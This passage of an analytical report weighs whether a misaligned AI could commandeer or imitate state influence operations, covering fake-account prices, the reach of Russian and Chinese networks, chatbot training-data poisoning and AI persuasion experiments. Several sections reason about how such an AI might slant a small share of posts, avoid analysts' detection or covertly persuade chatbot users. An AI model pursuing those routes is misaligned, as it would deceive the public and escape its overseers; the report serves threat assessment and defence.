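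The organisation behind a fake account may outlast it by years. Platforms took down almost 200 accounts from the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi within days of its launch, but the police unit that ran them was still there. A model working inside such a unit would get new accounts whenever the staff did. An AI that broke in from outside would have to replace the lost accounts itself, or rely on the owners to keep replacing them without noticing the intrusion.

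### The price of a new network

A new account is cheap. Platforms usually ask for a phone number and send it a code, and sellers with banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks those fees for more than 500 platforms in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

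| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Verifying 200,000 accounts on X at ten cents each would cost $20,000 if every purchase worked. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the 21% rate, a buyer of X accounts who paid for every failure would spend about $95,000.

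The price of verifying a fake account depends more on the country than on the platform. Verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. But an operator can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to talk about American elections. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so operators need local ones. Across 61 national elections, prices rose in the month before the vote by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers think influence operations caused the rise, though scammers and ordinary campaigns may also want more accounts at election time.

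Even these prices may overstate what a large network pays per account, because several accounts can share a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites older figures for Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts were in groups of five or more that shared one phone. A 42-cent SIM card that verifies five accounts costs about 8 cents per account.

Operators who want accounts with a history can now buy them as well as take over other people's. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes the owner was storing them to sell later as "pre-aged inventory". Meta lists them under fraud, but a state's contractor could presumably buy from the same stock. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that bought accounts defeat tests based on an account's age. It suggests looking for an abrupt change,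 such as six quiet years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political posts, but does not test the idea.

Accounts without followers can still crowd other posts out of search results if they post more than everyone else. Bier said the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest so that its citizens can't find the news. People who searched for major Chinese cities during the protests of November 2022 found escort advertisements and gambling posts.

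An AI could buy most of the accounts it might take from a state for persuasion, and for pennies. This weakens the case that a misaligned AI would need a state to have built a bot network first. An audience that chose to follow an account is harder to buy.

### Which operations reached real people

In 2026, AI developers rated most fake-account networks low on the Breakout Scale and gave higher ratings to operations that reached an audience someone else had built. The Russian operator who wrote about Africa had four Facebook pages, one with about 3,000 followers and three new ones with almost none. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four, because African news sites had published articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, an invented scholar.

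The campaign against Takaichi had no such help, and the content OpenAI found reached very few people. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and most of its posts on X got no likes, replies or reposts. OpenAI probably did not find everything.

State broadcasters reached more real people than any of the fake accounts in Anthropic's cases. Storm-1516, the Russian operation that claimed tens of millions of views for the Dubai apartments story, reaches large audiences by paying influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that JD Vance repeated one of the operation's made-up stories. That alone would put the operation in Category Five by Nimmo's definitions.

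Covert operations may also be replacing open propaganda as a source of new falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps a database of more than 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) found that in 2025 covert Russian operations overtook official state media as the largest source of these claims. However, this comparison counts every claim equally, regardless of how many people read it.

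### One prompt and six accounts

Rybar, a Russian network, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote for it. One user also wrote batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

In one case, a user asked for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than AI authorship.

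The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its post got more than 2,600 times as many views. That was one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account. If that pattern were general, views would grow faster than follower counts, perhaps because platforms recommend popular posts to people who don't follow the account.

But six posts can't show that the pattern is general. OpenAI gives follower counts only for the accounts at the two extremes. The posts also differed, and the operator may have given the best one to the biggest account. Views can also be fake. The University of Cambridge cites research showing that about ten euros buys some 90,000 views for a typical post. Somebody would have to repeatedly assign similar posts to accounts at random to separate the effect of the audience from that of the text.

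OpenAI also could not establish how the posts got from ChatGPT to the X accounts. The account with 600,000 followers might belong to Rybar, or to a sympathiser who takes suggestions but can refuse them. If it belongs to a sympathiser, an AI inside Rybar could offer that person a slanted post but couldn't publish it.

If a few accounts get most of the views, a model can slant an operation more easily through those accounts than by adding its message to 2% of all posts. Suppose ten of the invented agency's 1,000 accounts had nearly all the real followers, and each published five posts a day. A model that slanted only those accounts' posts would reach most of the audience with 50 slanted posts a day instead of 100. But these are also the posts that staff are most likely to read. An agency that had spent years building ten popular accounts would be foolish to let a model run them unsupervised,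 though it might do so with the other 990.

### What Twitter users saw in 2016

The most careful study of how a fake-account network affected its audience is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which examines the agency's activity before the 2016 American election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April and November 2016 and collected the posts in their feeds, so they could compare changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts that person could have seen.

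In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median user saw no Russian posts. Schroeder and colleagues noted that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who already supported its candidate.

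Most people did not follow the Russian accounts, and by election day 75–80% of exposures to their posts came from other users' retweets. 1% of the accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds, which fits the Rybar example on a much larger scale.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's voting, their political ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their opinions on eight issues, such as tariffs and the border wall. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size statisticians usually call small. Their best estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

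An effect too small for a survey of this size to detect could still matter in a very close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, for example. Eady and colleagues don't argue that the agency swung the state, and the evidence gives no reason to think it did.

The study has other limits. One per cent of 1,496 is about 15 people, so a few heavy users strongly affect the estimates. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a feed but not whether anyone read them. They couldn't assign exposure at random, studied only Twitter, and did not cover the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. They add that an operation can succeed through the reaction to its discovery, for example when people start to doubt whether an election was fair.

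The results are also weak evidence about long conversations with a model, because the agency mostly wrote short posts for anyone who happened to see them.

### AI in a fake newsroom

DCWeekly posed as a Washington news site but belonged to the Russian operation later named Storm-1516. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the site adopted AI, using 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The change was easy to date because the published text still contained notes from the model, including one that stated the aim of favouring Republicans and criticising Democrats.

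After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the months before. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, and counting the slow weeks would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that other changes at the same time, such as new staff or more money, contributed. The site also covered a wider range of topics, with more about crime, guns and international news.

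To test whether quality suffered, researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible whichever set their articles came from.

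AI let the operators publish more without making the articles less convincing to people paid to read them. The study did not measure how many people visited the site. If hardly anyone did, publishing 2.4 times as many articles made little difference, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect.

The ordinary articles were also meant to make the site look real, so that other people could link to its invented stories, such as one about Volodymyr Zelensky buying two yachts. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several more like it.

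The leaked notes show that the site also used the model to score possible source articles for importance. One piece about the American tax authority received 75 points. The researchers don't know whether a person reviewed the scores or software published the highest-scoring articles automatically. If software did, the model's scores determined what the site covered, and a tendency to score some subjects higher would have changed that coverage without putting a false or odd sentence into any article.

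### Changing the subject

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) examines 11 of Storm-1516's many stories about Zelensky's supposed luxuries. These 11, released between July 2023 and December 2024, involved yachts, a Bugatti, Cartier jewellery and a French vineyard. They suited researchers because almost nobody had used the word "Bugatti", for example, in a post about Zelensky before, and it's hard to discuss that story without it.

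Researchers call the operation's three-step method narrative laundering. Someone posts an invented story online, paid influencers and friendly outlets repeat it so that it seems to come from many places, and real people then pass it on. VIGINUM, the French government's unit for detecting foreign interference online, examined 77 of the operation's stories and did not find widespread use of bots; paid influencers did most of the spreading.

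For each story, the Clemson University researchers followed three shares from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. Their model is simple:

share of story *i* in week *t* = *aᵢ* + *Bₜ* + error

Here *aᵢ* is story *i*'s average share in the four weeks before release, and *Bₜ* is how far the share rose above that level in week *t*, averaged over the 11 stories. The table gives *Bₜ* in percentage points.

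| Week | Posts about Zelensky with the story's keyword | Posts about Zelensky alleging corruption | Google searches for Zelensky with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

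The rises in the release week are statistically significant in all three columns. After that, the only significant changes are in the keyword's share of posts one week later and its share of searches one and two weeks later.

About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, so 7.6% is roughly 5,700 a day. The corruption column matters most because it shows that the stories didn't just replace other accusations. Accusations of corruption rose from about 10% of the conversation to 17% for a week, then fell back. Over the full 78 weeks, the researchers estimate that the 11 stories raised the average by about a tenth.

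Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly. Yet posts debunking the accusations made up less than 0.4% of the conversation, and supporting posts outnumbered debunking posts by more than 27 to one.

Warren and colleagues argue that propaganda can work by changing what people talk about, even if it changes nobody's mind. They give two reasons. First, studies such as that of Eady and colleagues compare people who saw an operation's posts with people who did not, and will find little difference if the second group heard the same rumour from friends who retold it in their own words. Second, politicians judge what their supporters want partly from what they hear them discussing. Earlier research on Twitter found that American legislators followed the public's agenda more often than they set it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against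 funding for Ukraine.

Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that any marketing company would celebrate such a share of the conversation. But marketers also have to show that people bought something, and nobody has shown that these stories changed a vote on aid to Ukraine. Greene would probably have opposed the aid without the yacht story. Someone who searches for "Zelensky Bugatti" may be checking a story they doubt.

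The choice of stories may also exaggerate the effect. Researchers can study only the stories that somebody noticed and traced to Storm-1516, so stories that got little attention are less likely to be included. Warren and colleagues estimate that the whole operation accounted for 7–10% of the discussion of its chosen topics if its other stories did as well as these 11, but that assumption seems generous.

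Fake accounts could have inflated the number of posts on X. To check, the researchers removed posts from the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the results were similar or larger. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were curious.

The findings are compatible with the null results from 2016, because the two studies looked at different channels and outcomes. Together they suggest that operators can get more attention by paying people with audiences, but may persuade few people either way.

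A misaligned AI that wanted to delay a law might only need to provoke a burst of angry discussion, if that made legislators nervous. It could invent a new story every week at almost no cost. But each story's effect fades within a week or two, so the AI would have to get influencers to repeat every new one. It would therefore need the influence operation's money and contacts more than its bots.

### Reaching people through chatbots

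The Pravda network tries to avoid this problem by getting chatbots to repeat its claims. Its pages can end up in training text, and they can also turn up when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question. Any effect of training would be harder to undo, because the developer would have to find it and retrain the model, whereas a search tool can exclude the sites.

Estimates of the Pravda network's influence on chatbots differ. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. It attributed these references mainly to questions so obscure that reliable outlets had written nothing about them.

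Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims the network was known to promote, sometimes as someone trying to produce propaganda would, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so little can be inferred from either figure about the chatbots of late 2026.

Meta says it now filters known influence operations out of its training data, and that it first documented this danger in its 2025 reports. Such a filter works only on sources someone has already identified. It would remove a misaligned model's additions to the Pravda sites along with everything else there. It would be less useful against a slant in articles that real news sites agreed to publish, as some African sites did with Godsin's.

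### Who is watching

The United States government does less to find foreign influence networks than it did in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. The loss is greatest in investigations that private researchers can't take over, because they can't get search warrants. The FBI's work on Meliorator and Doppelganger relied on warrants, seized domains and a contractor's private notes. FBI agents can still open such cases, but fewer people are assigned to look for them.

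European governments have been moving the other way. VIGINUM publishes long technical reports, including the one on Storm-1516 that the Clemson researchers relied on. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, collects pro-Kremlin claims in a public database and reports regularly on foreign manipulation. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the OECD has set out how the Netherlands could build its own unit, modelled on those of France, Lithuania and Sweden. The French media regulator has also ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block sanctioned Russian outlets' accounts in France, after the companies ignored earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

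Platforms still carry out most removals of fake networks, and they share leads with one another and with researchers. In its bulletin for the second quarter of 2026, Google credits Meta with one lead and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab with two. But the platforms decide what to disclose. X, for example, gave the number of accounts in the Chinese network on its platform but didn't describe what most of them had posted.

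Outsiders without such data can easily draw false conclusions. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X then claimed that supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet online, supposedly because Russian bots had been running many of their accounts. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that AfD-related accounts had published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than on the previous Sunday, and that changes of up to 38% from one Sunday to the next were normal. The chart that had started the rumour measured Yandex's search crawler, which is unrelated to social media accounts.

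### Whether anyone would notice a change of control

Investigators attribute an operation by combining what NATO's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* calls technical, behavioural and contextual evidence. If an AI redirected an operation from the inside, most of this evidence would stay the same. Technical evidence, such as domains and servers, would still lead to the contractor, and behavioural evidence, such as accounts posting the same links together, would still reveal the same network. Only the context, meaning whose interests the messages serve, might look strange.

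A sudden change would be the easiest to see. If 1,000 accounts that had been complaining about food prices all switched to AI regulation on the same morning, anyone following them would ask why. They would probably conclude that the ministry had new orders or the contractor had a new client, since both happen often. Doppelganger's operators, for example, have changed countries, topics and methods several times without an AI directing them.

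A slant in 2% of posts would be much harder to spot by reading, but an analyst might find it with the Clemson method, because a keyword new to a network's posts stands out even at a low share, as "Bugatti" did. An analyst with all 5,000 of the invented agency's daily posts could list every new subject and would soon find the 100 posts about AI rules. The analyst would need to know which accounts belong to the network and observe them instead of having them removed at once. Platforms have the data but little reason to delay removals. Meta removes accounts for deception and coordination, whatever they post, so a redirected network would be about as likely to lose its accounts as before.

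Even an analyst who found the posts would struggle to tell whether an operator or a model had chosen their subject. About 200 accounts in X's Chinese network, or one in every thousand, posted about American AI and energy policy. Chinese operators have an obvious interest in that debate, and OpenAI caught some of them asking for such posts, so there is no reason to suspect that a model was pursuing its own agenda. But X's announcement would have read the same if a model had added those posts on its own.

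## Experiments on how far AI can change minds

Because researchers decide who sees a message, experiments can measure how persuasive it is separately from how many people it reaches. In the best recent experiments, AI models changed people's views more than champion debaters did. But the researchers also supplied people willing to sit and read the replies, which fake accounts rarely have.

### How a persuasion experiment works

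Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can talk people into supporting a road toll. They recruit 2,000 people online and ask each to rate the toll from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). Half, chosen at random, then chat with a bot that argues for the toll, while the other half chat with a bot about gardening. Everyone rates the toll again. If the first group now averages 58 and the second 50, the bot's effect is 8 points.

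The people who talked about gardening are the control group. Some people give a different answer simply because someone has asked them twice, and the control group reveals how much of the change comes from that. Random selection keeps the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything from age to stubbornness. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first answer:

second rating = *a* + *b* × first rating + *effect* × *T* + error

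Here *T* is 1 for people who heard the argument and 0 for the control group.

An effect of 8 points on this scale could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that 16 people in every 100 moved by 50 points while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Other studies ask a yes-or-no question, so one point means one person in 100. A few studies contact people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasted.

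### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a project of the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal and then had a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for it. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the participants which.

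To give the humans a strong chance against the AI, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

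| Persuader | Effect compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

No single human outperformed the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

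The fourth experiment measured what people did. Participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that a choice about pennies may reveal little about larger donations. That seems fair, and it applies even more to choices such as whom to vote for.

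Attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of that work, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not consistently the ones that led people to act.

Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants hadn't merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because most of the effect faded, an operator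 who wanted to change a vote would do best to talk to people shortly before it.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates, rather than policies, before three national elections. In the United States, people spent about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, so the bots probably had less to tell them that was new.

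These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reached a similar result in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 people and seven models. Together, these studies are strong evidence that AI can change political opinions. But the voters in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and still went ahead with the conversation.

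### More claims, fewer of them true

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from how much it wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and a correlation can't establish why the claims worked. With more claims, people may have been more likely to meet an argument that suited them, or they may have taken the number itself as a sign of a strong case.

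This weakens the case that an AI would keep its advantage when running fake accounts. An account posing as a retired nurse can't pass as human if it answers every message within a second with 294 words of statistics. To seem human, the model would have to work under the same limits that erased its lead. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and it could do so in thousands of conversations at once.

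Pushing a model to supply facts also makes it less truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with more than 42,000 people giving 76,977 responses. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive made it less accurate.

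Readers gave little sign of noticing this. In the later contest with the debaters, how much people felt a partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When allowed to lie, they could raise belief as well as lower it. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote the theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. But a state running an open-weight model could leave out the instruction and would have no reason to send the correction.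 The mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward give a more lasting reason for comfort. People whom the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably differently, while those it had talked into one hardly did. If that holds outside the laboratory, an operator can't count on converts to spread a false story.

### Posts and personal targeting

Fake accounts mostly publish posts and articles rather than hold conversations, and AI became good at this kind of writing early on. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same points. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the main claim, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47% of those who read the original. A model that now looks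 primitive was thus nearly as persuasive as the propagandists, which fits what Wack and colleagues later found when a Russian site started using AI.

Conversations with AI seem to be more persuasive than single messages, though researchers disagree about by how much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive in the study of 19 models. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that letting people interact with the AI added little to the effect of one generic message. On either finding, a good message has about two-thirds or more of a conversation's effect on people who read it.

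Outside experiments, many people don't read the messages they are sent. Northeastern University (2026) describes a study in which text messages sent before the 2018 American midterm elections raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The texts asked people to vote, not to change their opinions, so the comparison with AI persuasion is loose. But that average includes everybody who deleted the text, and experiments on AI persuasion usually leave such people out.

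The study of 19 models found that tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographic details barely made them more persuasive, and Argyle and colleagues found much the same. A model can also learn a person's objections during the conversation, without data on their age or income.

These findings reduce the value of personal data, one of the things a state was supposed to have that an AI couldn't easily copy. GoLaxy's claimed profiles of American politicians and the Malaysian voter records would probably make an argument only slightly more convincing. They could still help an operator decide whom to contact, but an experiment can't measure that benefit because its participants have already been recruited. An operator could also use the data to frighten or blackmail people rather than persuade them.

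Hiding the AI can also make it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with a model, but some thought it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. If the pattern also holds for politics, a persona posing as a fellow citizen will meet more resistance than a chatbot that discloses it is AI.

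Suspicion about an AI's motives can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so warnings help but don't fully protect people.

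### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all these experiments put people straight into an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

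The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The simplest explanation for the small covert effect is that the subject rarely came up. People ask chatbots for help with recipes and spreadsheets, and many could go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If a covert argument worked as well as an open conversation and its effect didn't fade, the result could be produced by about one in eleven participants having one.

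But covert arguments probably did work less well. A chatbot that has to go unnoticed can't fit 37 claims about trade policy into an answer about a tax form. The effect of anything it said in the second week also had six weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. The overall averages can't separate these explanations. Comparing people who raised the topic often with those who never did would help, although people who keep bringing up a policy may also hold firmer views on it.

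Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The same limit applies to the model in the invented agency, which had to put its remarks about AI regulation inside complaints about the price of bread. Unlike the covert chatbot, a fake account can raise a subject without waiting for someone to ask, but readers can ignore it.

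### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a "delta" to a commenter who changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

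The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the experiment broke the community's rules. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, which broke the story, later added that Reddit was making formal legal demands. The researchers dropped their plans to publish.

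A preliminary write-up ranked the AI comments near the top of the community for persuasiveness. Even comments written without information about the reader reached the 98th percentile, close behind the personalised ones, which is another sign that targeting adds little.

The ranking is close to useless as a measure of how many minds the AI accounts changed. A delta can mean that someone abandoned an opinion or that they met a point they hadn't considered, and nobody checked what the person thought a month later. The ranking compares the accounts with other users' records, not with a control group. People also go to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so they were an even more willing audience than most paid participants. Linch still considers the study more realistic than laboratory work, because anyone using AI to manipulate the public would also lie and ignore the rules. The study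 is good evidence that AI accounts with false biographies can join a community and participate successfully for months.

### The cost of a listener

People have to receive an argument before it can persuade them, and Chen and colleagues (2025) included this step in their estimates in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. Using two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaign conditions, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably pays for getting people's attention, which AI does not make cheaper.

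Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in Science, describes a Facebook advertisement in which Yale researchers offered people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. Of the 8,000 people it reached, only 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages.

American campaigns tried something similar in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that can text with thousands of voters a day, some of them trying to change people's minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. A vendor quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* put the reply rate higher, at 5–10%, but also said that 2.5 million texts produced 20,000 to 30,000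 conversations, or about one per hundred texts.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The reply rates are better evidence than this result, which at most rules out a huge effect, because many other things affect elections and AI-generated advertisements are still a form of advertising.

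### From a million people to a few thousand

The experimental effects look very different once people can decline to take part. Imagine an operator who wants to change the opinions of a million people, and assume that:

- all of them hold the view the operator wants to change
- those who take part react like the participants of Velez and colleagues, so that one point means one person in a hundred giving a different answer
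- those who don't take part are unaffected, and nobody passes the arguments on
- the share who take part is 0.9% (as with the Facebook advertisement), 1.7% (as with the campaign texts), or 0.26% (the 15% or so of repliers who stay for a long conversation)
- these shares also apply to a covert chatbot, although nobody has measured how many people would adopt one from an operator and keep using it for eight weeks

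| Who takes part | People | Open conversation (21 points) | Covert chatbot (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.7% | 17,000 | 3,570 | 170 |
| 0.9% | 9,125 | 1,916 | 91 |
| 0.26% | 2,550 | about 540 | about 26 |

At a reply rate of 1.7%, the open conversation changes 3,570 answers instead of 210,000. If the effect then fades as it did after the contest with the debaters, when about 14% of it remained, about 500 people will still hold the new view ten months later. Even these figures are probably too high, because they assume that everyone who replies has a full conversation. The people who reply may also be easier to persuade than average, or they may be supporters who wanted someone to agree with.

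The top right-hand figure is important because the 1-point effect already includes people who never mentioned the policy, so they only have to use the chatbot. A company whose assistant already had a million users could change 10,000 answers without recruiting anyone. To match that, an operator inviting strangers to an open debate would have to get 4.8% of them to take part. A misaligned AI would therefore persuade more people with a mediocre covert argument in a popular assistant than with an excellent open one in a state's text messages. This supports the objection that chatbots are a larger channel than bot networks.

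A rich state could contact more people. At $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, $10 million would persuade between 135,000 and 208,000 voters, if the price stayed the same. At the 1.7% reply rate, persuading 135,000 would require contacting about 38 million people. An operation of that size would be hard to keep secret, and most of the people it contacted would find it a nuisance.

### Who pays attention to an influence operation

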